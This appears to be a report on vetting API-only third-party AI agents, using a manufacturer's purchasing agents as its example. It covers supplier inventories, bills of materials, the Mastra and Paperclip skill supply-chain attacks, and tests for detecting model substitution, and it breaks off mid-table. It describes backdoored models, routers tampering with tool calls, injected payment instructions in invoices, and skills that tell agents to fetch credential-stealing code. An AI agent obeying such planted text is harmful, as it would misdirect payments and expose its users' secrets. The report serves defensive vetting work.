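# Vetting third-party AI agents that can be reached only through an API

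## What a third-party agent is and what its buyer can see

A third-party AI agent is software, built around a language model, that an outside supplier develops and runs and a customer uses as a service. The customer's software sends the agent a task through an API, the interface that carries requests to the supplier's system and returns the answers. Vetting such an agent means finding out, before relying on it, what it consists of, whether it does what the supplier claims, and how much damage it could do if it does not. A buyer who has only the API must do this without seeing the model, its training or the other companies' services behind the agent.

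### Models, tool calls and agents

A language model continues the text it is given, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its weights, usually billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine what it produces. On its own, a model only writes text, so it cannot open a file or pay an invoice.

An agent adds a loop and a set of tools to a model. The software around the model sends it a task and a list of available tools, such as one that searches a supplier database and one that creates a payment order. The model can reply with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software carries out the call, sends the result back to the model, and repeats this until the model produces a final answer. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that if somebody tampers with a tool call, the agent executes the tampered version,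 and the harm depends on what its tools can reach.

In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work and messages to one another to complete a task, often under a coordinating agent that splits up the job. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies come to have such systems when business units automate their own work separately and the work turns out to be connected. For example, an agent that processes new hires needs another to open their computer accounts and a third to set up payroll. The paper's guidance assumes that one organisation controls how every agent is set up, but a company that buys its agents lacks that control.

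*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, cites a mid-2025 McKinsey poll of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Very few companies could build an agent entirely themselves, including the model. In the index, only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models, and most other agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company can also rent one of those models and build its own agent around it. A vendor sells the remaining work of writing the model's instructions, connecting it to databases and business software, and maintaining the agent. The buyer avoids this work but cannot see most of how the agent operates.

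### A purchasing department with three bought agents

The example throughout this report is a manufacturer that wants to automate its purchasing. It writes its own coordinating agent, which takes requests such as "find a cheaper source for these valves" and hands parts of the work to three agents, each from a different vendor. The research agent looks for suppliers and compares them. The contract agent reads draft contracts and reports the price, the payment terms and any unusual clauses. The payment agent matches invoices against those terms and prepares payment orders.

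The research vendor started from an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download), trained it further, and pays a hosting company to run it. The contract vendor and the payment vendor use the same closed model from a large developer, and neither has told the buyer. The contract vendor connects to that developer directly, while the payment vendor goes through a router, a service that forwards requests and answers between an agent and model providers.

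The manufacturer believes it has bought three independent products and relies on their independence. If the contract agent misreads a payment clause, the payment agent should notice that the invoice doesn't match. But two agents built on the same model may well misread the clause in the same way, a failure that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Because so many vendors draw on three model families, a buyer can easily end up with this kind of overlap by accident.

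The payment vendor has ordinary reasons for using a router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual ones: a router manages access keys, cuts costs, switches to another model when one fails, and puts many providers behind a single endpoint, the API address the agent connects to. The drawback, as Xie and colleagues explain, is that the whole exchange exists as readable text at the router, because the agent's encrypted session ends there and the router opens a second session to the provider.

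Real products also have undisclosed suppliers. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own proxy and reading the model's identifier in a request. Cursor then confirmed it and said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. The commercial licence ran through a third company, Fireworks, which hosts models for others, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). The manufacturer could not use the developer's method, because its three agents run on their vendors'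 servers and the requests from vendor to model never cross its network.

### Who can see and change what

Five kinds of party appear in the example.

| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model under the contract and payment agents, and also runs it | Training data, weights, and the requests that reach its servers | The weights, the version on offer, the safety filters |
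| Host | Runs the research agent's model | The weights and the requests it processes | Which model or version answers, and with what settings |
| Router operator | Sits between the payment agent and its model | Every request and answer as plain text, including any passwords or keys in them | The request, the answer and the destination |
| Agent vendor | Sells one of the three agents | Its own instructions and tools, the buyer's tasks, the model's answers as they arrive | The instructions, the tools, the choice of model |
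| Buyer | The manufacturer | The tasks it sends, the results it gets, and actions inside its own systems | The wording of tasks, the agent's permissions, whether to keep the agent |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops both the model behind ChatGPT Agent and the software around it. HubSpot, by contrast, sells a tool that customers use to configure their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

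Records, like control, are spread across several companies. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, note that each organisation typically keeps its own logs under its own retention rules, so nobody can trace an event from end to end. If the payment agent prepares an order to the wrong bank account, the manufacturer has the order, the vendor may have the model's answer as received, and the developer may have the answer as sent. Comparing the two copies of the answer would show whether the router had changed anything, but different companies hold them, and the manufacturer has a contract with only one of those companies.

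### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have to an AI system. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on an input), its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

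"Black-box" hides large differences for somebody who is buying a finished agent, so a finer scale is more useful here:

1. The finished agent. The buyer sends a task and sees a result. The vendor's instructions, tools and filters all stand between the buyer and the model, and the buyer cannot tell which of them shaped a given answer.
2. Raw chat with the model. The tester writes to the model directly, without the vendor's additions. Anyone can rent this for a commercial model, but a buyer who does not know which model the vendor uses does not know what to rent.
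3. Output probabilities. With each token the API also returns how probable the model made it, and often the nearest alternatives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that an evaluator can then estimate the spread of a model's behaviour directly, where otherwise it would have to ask the same question many times.
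4. Control of the message format. A chat service wraps every message in markers that show who is speaking. A tester who controls the markers can leave the user's message out, or write the first words of the model's answer and see how it continues.
5. Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions leave dormant.
6. Weights. The tester can run the model on its own machines and examine the activations and gradients.
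7. Training data. The tester can look at what the model learned from and how the developer selected it.

These levels are not strictly cumulative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. A developer may also disclose its training method without the data. Cursor later described its training recipe in a paper, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed. The labels also vary between sources. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for testers who can also redefine what the training rewards. A buyer who reads that an auditor had "grey-box access" should ask for a list of what the auditor could do.

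A buyer normally gets only the finished agent. For 9 of the 30 agents in the index, the customer can choose among models from different providers, and so at least knows which models to rent for a separate test. Even the most limited access described in the audit literature is more than a buyer usually gets. The black-box methods listed by Charnock and colleagues include access to versions of the model without its safety training, its unedited reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four grades of audit. The weakest, "limited assurance", typically takes a few weeks and gives the auditor several model versions, control over system settings and some non-public information. The limits of outside testing that these papers describe are therefore limits faced by testers with more access than a typical buyer has.

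Testing from the outside still gives a buyer concrete evidence about the actual system on sale. The results match how the system would behave in practice only if it handles test questions the way it handles ordinary work, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes too strong a claim for a buyer to rely on when it calls that match guaranteed. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Public documents do little to make up for this weakness. For the business agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information in 69 of 104 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact.

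### Four ways the purchase can go wrong

The payment vendor may pay for the large developer's model while the router sends the requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. This report also uses the term for an altered version of the right model, such as one the host has compressed to save computing power. Even if the motive is harmless, test results for the advertised model no longer describe what the buyer is using. A service may also divert only a share of its traffic, which *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats as a separate case. A buyer who sends a handful of test questions could easily miss this.

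Somebody may alter the model's answers on their way to the agent. For example, the right model may produce a tool call with the supplier's correct bank account number, and the router that passes it on may replace the number. The payment agent then receives a well-formed order with nothing visibly wrong. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 of 428 routers injected malicious code into answers. It also notes that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check that would protect an answer all the way to the client.

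The model itself may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that was put there by training and appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The model under the payment agent might handle every ordinary invoice correctly but write a different account number whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. Securing the route does not prevent this. The protected router that Xie and colleagues designed assumes that the provider and the model can be trusted, and it would deliver the harmful tool call intact.

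Finally, a component may be compromised, or may change after the purchase. An agent also depends on software packages, prompt templates and plugins, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists hijacked maintainer accounts and malicious updates among the ways to compromise them. Ordinary updates can cause errors too. If the contract vendor moves to a newer model and its agent starts to report payment terms as dates instead of numbers of days, the payment agent may misread them. The manufacturer's tests from before the purchase would not reveal this, because they were run on the earlier version.

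The categories partly overlap, since a compromised component can be a model file with a backdoor in it, but they are worth separating because they call for different checks. Even a perfect identity check will pass a backdoored model if it is the model the buyer was billed for. Months of good behaviour in testing are weak evidence of how the agent will behave after its next update.

### Dishonest suppliers and deceived ones

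Any of these failures can happen whether the vendor is lying or unaware of the problem. The payment vendor may know that its router uses a cheaper model, or it may be paying full price for the model it thinks it is getting. It cannot easily tell, because an agent has no way to distinguish the provider's exact answer from a substitute that the router returns, as Xie and colleagues observe. The research vendor may have unknowingly downloaded an open-weight model that contains a backdoor. A router operator can also be a victim, since Liu and colleagues showed that leaked keys and weak configuration can draw apparently honest routers into the same abuse. Even the model's developer may not know what somebody planted in its training data.

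Whether the vendor is deceived or dishonest, the manufacturer sees the same thing, a payment order with the wrong account number. A deceived vendor can help by saving the model's answers, comparing them with answers from a direct connection to the developer, and dropping the router. If the vendor is dishonest, the manufacturer needs evidence that the vendor does not control, such as a record from the developer or the host.

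The difference also limits how far the manufacturer can rely on a vendor's written statement that the payment agent runs on a particular model. The vendor may believe the statement and be wrong, so the manufacturer has to ask how the vendor knows. A vendor that connects directly to the developer and one that relies on a router's price list may give the same answer on a questionnaire for very different reasons.

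## List every supplier behind the agent

An inventory for a bought agent lists each component, the company responsible for it and the evidence for the entry. The later checks depend on this inventory. The manufacturer cannot test whether the payment agent runs on the promised model until it knows which model the vendor promised. It also needs to know what its agents contain to tell whether a newly reported compromise of a software package affects them.

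Few companies seem to have such a list. Rob Smith, who runs an advisory firm, wrote in a commentary for SC Media (2026) that almost nobody he has talked to can say which agent frameworks their company runs, who built them and who has rated them. His evidence is anecdotal, but his explanation is plausible. He says frameworks come bundled inside other software, so nobody buys them separately. A company that buys a whole agent is even further removed from the framework, which is inside the vendor's software.

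### How to build the inventory

1. **Identify the company that signed.** Take the legal name and registration number from the contract and compare them with the company register, the invoices and the owner of the API's web domain. The vendor's brand name may belong to a different company from the one that owes the manufacturer a remedy.
2. **Follow one task.** Ask the vendor to trace an ordinary invoice from its arrival to the finished payment order, naming each company whose computers handle it. This brings out the host, the router, the model provider and any outside tools.
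3. **Ask what the vendor built the agent from.** Tracing a task misses whatever happened earlier. The manufacturer needs the base model and its exact version, any fine-tuning and who did it, and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions, which the model receives with every task). It also needs the agent's skills and the orchestration framework, the ready-made software that runs the agent's loop and passes work between its parts.
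4. **Put the same questions to each supplier the vendor names.** A router buys from other companies, and some of those may buy from others again. Continue until you reach a company that makes the component itself or one that will not answer, and write down where the chain stopped.
5. **Record the source and date of each entry.** Keep apart what the manufacturer observed itself, what an independent document confirms, what the supplier merely declares, and what nobody has answered. "None" and "unknown" are different entries. A vendor that writes "no fine-tuning" has made a claim that the manufacturer can hold it to, and a vendor that skipped the question has not.

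A vendor that handles personal data under European law usually already keeps a list of the other processors it passes the data to, because it needs its customers' authorisation to use them. That list should name the host, the router and the model provider, but it will not name the makers of software that the vendor runs on its own machines, such as the framework.

### The payment agent's inventory

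After a first round of questions, the manufacturer's table for the payment agent might look like this:

| Component | Entry | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The registered company that signed the contract | Contract, company register, invoices | Whether a contractor develops the agent |
| Base model | A named closed model from a large developer | Vendor's answer | The exact version, and whether requests reach that model |
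| Fine-tuning | "None" | Vendor's answer | Any independent confirmation |
| System prompt | Exists, but confidential | Vendor's answer | The text, and who can change it |
| Tools | Invoice reader, currency converter, payment-order tool | The manufacturer's own logs for payment orders, the vendor's answer for the rest | Who runs the currency converter |
| Skills | *Blank* | None | Whether the agent uses any, and where they come from |
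| Orchestration framework | Mastra | Vendor's bill of materials | The version installed |
| Host of the agent's software | A large cloud provider | Vendor's list of data processors | Who else can log in to the servers |
| Router | A routing company | Vendor's answer, list of data processors | Which models it falls back on |
| Router's suppliers | *Blank* | None | Everything |

Most of the filled rows are based only on what the vendor has said. The manufacturer can check some of these from outside, for instance by testing whether the agent's answers look like those of the named model. For others, such as the system prompt, the manufacturer depends on the vendor to provide better evidence than a statement, and some kinds of evidence are stronger than others.

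### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the publisher signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, as long as the secret key hasn't been stolen. A provenance record is a signed statement of which automated build produced a package and from which source code.

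Mastra, the framework in the table, is real, and an attack on it in June 2026 is a good test of what these records can catch. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* describes it as an open-source framework for building AI agents. Developers install it from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 June an attacker used an account with publishing rights to release altered versions of Mastra's packages. CrowdStrike (2026) counts at least 131 of them, Microsoft's *Postinstall payload inside Mastra npm supply chain compromise* (2026) more than 140, and Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* (2026) 143.

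According to Microsoft, the only change in the altered version of the main package was one added dependency, a look-alike of a popular date library. Installing the package ran a hidden program that let the attacker send further commands to the machine, even if the developer never used the package. Microsoft attributes the attack to a North Korean state group.

Sources differ on how the attacker got in. Chainguard describes a former contributor's account, while SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting CrowdStrike's findings, describes a Mastra employee whom the attackers approached on LinkedIn and drew into a video call. Either way the account was genuine, so the malicious packages would have passed a check that a known maintainer had published them. Chainguard reports that every legitimate Mastra release had a provenance record and no malicious version did, so an installer that required one would have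 rejected all the malicious versions. Chainguard sells vetted packages and so benefits from this conclusion, but Microsoft's findings support it. Microsoft noticed the attack because someone had published version 1.13.1 of the main package by hand, whereas every earlier version had come from Mastra's automated build, and because the public source code contained no matching change.

An attacker who controls the build can get around this check. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a malicious Python package from July 2026 called paperclip-ai. Its public source code was harmless, but the automated build ignored that code, fetched a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand, and published it through the same kind of authenticated connection that Mastra's genuine releases used. A record of that build could have correctly named the attacker's repository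 as the origin of a package that stole passwords. Outside researchers found the malicious code and reported the package within an hour, but the package's origin would not have revealed the attack.

The manufacturer cannot run any of these checks on the payment agent because it never receives the files. It can ask whether the vendor's systems reject packages without a provenance record, and whether anyone there installed or updated Mastra on 17 June. The malicious packages were available only briefly (Chainguard gives 45 minutes in one place and about 84 in another). The version number missing from the table matters because a vendor that had already locked its version would have avoided them.

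### What a bill of materials declares

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a piece of software's components, with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. A bill of materials for AI also lists models and data. *Driving AI Transparency* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) traces official support for the idea to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that these lists should cover AI models and what they depend on, including data.

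The more detailed guidance is recent. In June 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including Germany's BSI, set out the concept in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements, grouped into seven clusters according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says that identifiers, hashes, licences and dependencies carry over from ordinary SBOMs. The new elements include the model's lineage and training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and the controls against prompt injection (text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction).

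The G7 list is voluntary, and the French agency ANSSI warns in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it will probably change as the technology does. The list supplements the general rules for SBOMs. Those rules changed on 29 July 2026, when CISA and agencies from more than a dozen countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new edition replaces a 2021 baseline and extends to AI systems and to software sold as an online service, which is how the manufacturer buys its agents. A buyer writing to a vendor in late 2026 can therefore ask for a document that meets both lists.

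A bill of materials lists only what the supplier declares. If a vendor's router replaces a model without the vendor's knowledge, an honest bill of materials will still list the original model. A vendor may also leave something out, as Cursor did with the model underlying Composer 2.

A list that names the right packages can still give the wrong versions. The altered Mastra packages required version 1.11.21 of the look-alike library or any compatible later version. The attacker had published a harmless 1.11.21 the day before as bait, then added the malicious code in version 1.11.22 about 18 hours later, and npm installed the newer version automatically. A bill of materials compiled from the packages' stated requirements would have shown 1.11.21. The manufacturer should ask for the versions the vendor actually installed, with their hashes.

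No bill of materials describes how the agent behaves. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) listed six questions an auditor needs to answer about an agent's harmful action, including where the risk entered, what triggered the action and whether the problem spread to other agents. They judged that bills of materials, with or without the AI elements, help partly with the question of where the risk entered and not at all with the other five.

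Even if every row of the payment agent's table is complete and true, an invoice could still contain a sentence telling the agent to pay into a new account, and the agent could obey it. A signature on the model's weights also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that somebody planted before the developer signed them.

Li and colleagues propose a richer record that connects the list of components to the agent's goals, reasoning and actions as it runs. They rate their own design as fully answering all six questions, and they tested it on four attack scenarios. A vendor could keep such a record, but a buyer with only an API could not, because nearly everything it covers happens on the vendor's side.

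### What an agent card claims

The payment agent may also come with an agent card, a short structured file that gives the agent's name, provider, address and version, the kinds of task it offers to do, and how to log in. Agents publish these cards as part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different vendors discover one another and exchange tasks. A coordinating agent can read several cards and choose which agent gets a job.

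The vendor writes the card, and the protocol does not test its claims. The payment agent's card might list "match invoices to contract terms" among its abilities, whether or not the agent does this well. An agent whose card exaggerates may even receive more work than a competitor whose card is accurate. The protocol also does not require the vendor to name the underlying model, the router or other suppliers, so a card fills few rows of the inventory. Vendors can sign their cards, and a valid signature confirms who issued the card and that nobody has changed it, but not that its claims are true.

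A card is still worth saving. If it lists a different company from the contract, or an address outside the vendor's domain, the manufacturer can ask why.

### Tools on somebody else's server

The currency converter in the table could be an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to connect to outside tools. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the system into hosts (the applications that use the tools), servers (the programs that offer them), and registries (the catalogues where developers find servers). Members of the public supply thousands of these servers.

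OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software weaknesses, lists this kind of exposure as ASI04, "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities", in its top ten risks for agentic applications. The category covers third-party models, tools, prompts and other agents that are malicious or have been compromised or tampered with. Developers of conventional software usually choose its components when they build it, but an agent may load a tool's description, a prompt or another agent in the middle of a task. The manufacturer's inventory can therefore go out of date without the vendor releasing a new version.

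Users of a remote MCP server have only its address, so they cannot hash its code, read it or compare it with the source, as they could with a downloaded package. The publisher may show a clean repository and run something else. For its Plug and Pray report, Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed.

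These percentages probably do not share a base. Infosecurity Magazine ties one set of results to "flagged" MCP servers, the ones Ox considered suspicious. Of those, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code during installation or import. The magazine gives no base for the 67% or the 82%. The 82% most likely describes flagged servers, since otherwise four out of five MCP servers would be malicious, and the 67% may describe flagged servers too. If so, neither figure estimates the risk of an ordinary server that a vendor might choose. It is also unclear whether the comparison of 70% with 93% covers all the components or only suspicious ones. The study is better evidence that many servers with no identifiable owner and no checkable code exist than of how common they are.

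If an MCP server runs on a third company's machines, the payment vendor may be as unable to inspect it as the manufacturer is to inspect the vendor's own software.

Catalogues and badges do little to fill the gap. In an earlier test, OX Security found that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces failed to block a malicious server. *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*, by Island, also a security vendor, looked for MCP packages whose owner matched an organisation that GitHub, the code-hosting site, had verified. It found no match for 92% of packages with an identifiable owner, and Island points out that a match would confirm only that the organisation controls a web domain. If the payment vendor answers that its currency converter "comes from a verified marketplace", the manufacturer still needs the operator's name and what the vendor itself did to check the server before it can fill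 in the row.

### Skills that changed after people had installed them

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads to do a particular job. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* explains that a call to an MCP server leaves parameters and a response that defenders can log. A log can also show that an agent loaded a skill, but the skill's effect depends on the model's reasoning and the rest of the conversation.

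Attackers exploited this in July 2026 through skills.sh, a public catalogue of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs reconstructed the attack. On 2 July, somebody created a look-alike of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its code. By 5 July, the copied skills were being installed from skills.sh, still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched up to 127 locations on a computer for passwords and access keys. The skills ranked eighth on the catalogue's trending list that day.

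The main skill files still described legitimate work. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read just the main file would have found nothing wrong. The skills stayed up for about three weeks after the change, whereas researchers reported each of the attacker's two PyPI packages in less than two hours. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills by 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the install counter had passed 1.7 million, but it included repeated installs across several related skills, and nobody knows how many people the attack reached. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

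The campaign does not fit easily with Ox's figure of 82%. An inspection before adoption may catch a component that is malicious from its first version, even though there is no clean copy to compare it with. The Paperclip skills would have passed such an inspection on 5 July, and only a later inspection or a comparison with the earlier text would have caught the change. The inventory therefore needs more than each skill's name and publisher, since both stayed the same while the contents changed. The payment vendor should supply a hash of every file in each skill, including the secondary documents, and say whether the agent uses a saved copy or fetches the current one each time. Saved copies still need monitoring after adoption, because the vendor's updates can introduce malicious changes.

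### Blanks and overlaps

The manufacturer will not fill every row, and it should pursue the missing entries starting with the components that could do the most harm to a payment. The router's suppliers come first, because any of them could read or change the agent's requests and answers. The skills row comes next, since a skill can redirect the agent's work while leaving little trace in the logs. The currency converter is less urgent because, although an unknown operator could falsify an amount, the manufacturer can easily check exchange rates elsewhere. If the vendor will not fill an important row, the manufacturer can treat that component as untrusted and give the agent less authority.

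Comparing the three agents' inventories would also show the manufacturer that the contract and payment agents share a model. Frameworks can overlap too. If all three vendors had installed Mastra on the morning of 17 June, one stolen account could have exposed all three agents, even if each used a different model.

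## Check that the API serves the model that was sold

The payment vendor says its agent is built on a large developer's closed model, but so far the manufacturer has only the vendor's word for it. Anyone who can get genuine answers from that model can test the claim from outside by comparing them with the endpoint's answers. Even if the endpoint passes, the model could still contain a backdoor.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same request can produce different answers from the same model. The tester therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the endpoint does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* expresses honest service as a null hypothesis:

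$$H_0:\; P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the buyer's range of tasks}$$

The null hypothesis is that the API and the model that was sold have the same distribution of outputs for every prompt tested. Substitution means that the distributions differ for at least some of those prompts. A test can reject the null hypothesis but cannot prove it, so a pass means only that the sample showed no clear difference.

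Two simpler checks don't work well. Asking the model for its name reveals at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can often make it claim another name. Comparing answers word for word fails even with randomness switched off. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found no exact matches between answers from commercial services and those from a local copy in 100 questions to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probably because hardware and serving software introduce small differences.

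### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text from both sides:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main experiments used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. Send each prompt about 10 times to the endpoint and 10 times to a trusted source of the claimed model, with the same settings.
3. Score the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
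4. Combine the average scores into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, reject the null hypothesis.

The formula in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

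where p and p′ are answers from the trusted source, q and q′ are answers from the endpoint, k is the similarity score and 𝔼 means the average. Suppose that two trusted answers agree at 20 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 24, and one of each at 15. The distance is then 20 + 24 − 30 = 14. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero.

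With 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered versions, including compressed, watermarked and retrained models. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

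A test can show that the model behind an API differs from the one that was sold, but not why. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, which could mean that the company served a different model or that it chose a setting badly.

### Matching answers to known models

LLMmap, by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, is a fingerprinting method meant to identify the model behind an endpoint. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it in *KBF*, they sent the endpoint eight fixed questions. The software turned the answers into a list of numbers and reported the known model whose stored list was closest. The endpoint failed if that was not the model the supplier claimed.

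This method requires a database of the claimed model and its likely substitutes, built from the answers of genuine copies. The tester doesn't need the models' weights, so it works for closed models. But picking the nearest entry always produces a name, even when the true model is missing. The distance to that entry is a partial safeguard, since a poor match to every entry suggests that the API is serving a model outside the database.

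### Ranking answers against a local copy

For models with public weights, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a copy on the tester's own machine:

1. Take 100 prompts of the kind that users ordinarily write.
2. For each prompt, get one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy.
3. Give every answer a score based on how high its tokens stood in the local copy's own ranking of likely next tokens.
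4. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
5. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so the fractions should be spread evenly. A different model will tend to produce answers that are unusually likely or unlikely under the local copy, and the fractions will bunch together. A standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread.

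The test sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, so it is harder to recognise than a test that repeats its questions. It is also less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. One provider's service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test rejected it in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to about 21%.

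Their method needs an authentic copy of the model and its token probabilities, so the manufacturer could use the method only if it knew which open-weight model its research vendor runs. Neither the manufacturer nor the payment vendor could use it on the payment agent's closed model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both this test and the MMD test check whether answers match a distribution, without reproducing the random choices behind a particular answer. The tests therefore cannot certify that the right model wrote a particular payment order.

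### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues use questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of an uncommon chemical. Nearly every model gets common facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. Between these extremes are questions that a model answers the same way each time but other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model repeats it.

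The tester first uses the official API to generate candidate questions and keeps those that get the same answer under different wordings and settings. Next, the tester asks the official API these questions again and counts how often its answers differ from the earlier ones. The tester raises this rate of ordinary disagreement to a cautious upper limit to allow for chance. Finally, the tester puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and calculates how likely its number of mismatches would be if the true mismatch rate were at that limit. If the probability is below 5%, the endpoint fails.

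For GPT-5.4, the official endpoint gave conflicting answers to about 5 of 317 questions, or 1.6%. The upper limit is roughly 4%. An endpoint that answered all 317 would fail at about 20 mismatches.

In tests with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, which a supplier has less reason to make. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests on honest endpoints or in 28 more in September 2026, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The method's designers ran all the tests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 after the questions had been created.

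### An audit of shadow APIs

The most detailed published evidence on resold models is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German centre for information security. It covers "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models in regions where the developers do not offer it. These services use their own accounts with the developers and do not disclose where they send requests.

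The researchers looked for such services in the code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed before the researchers wrote up their results.

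They tested eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025, using the official APIs for comparison. LLMmap matched the 24 endpoints as follows, where "distant" means that the right model was nearest but its distance was more than 1.25 times the official API's.

| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
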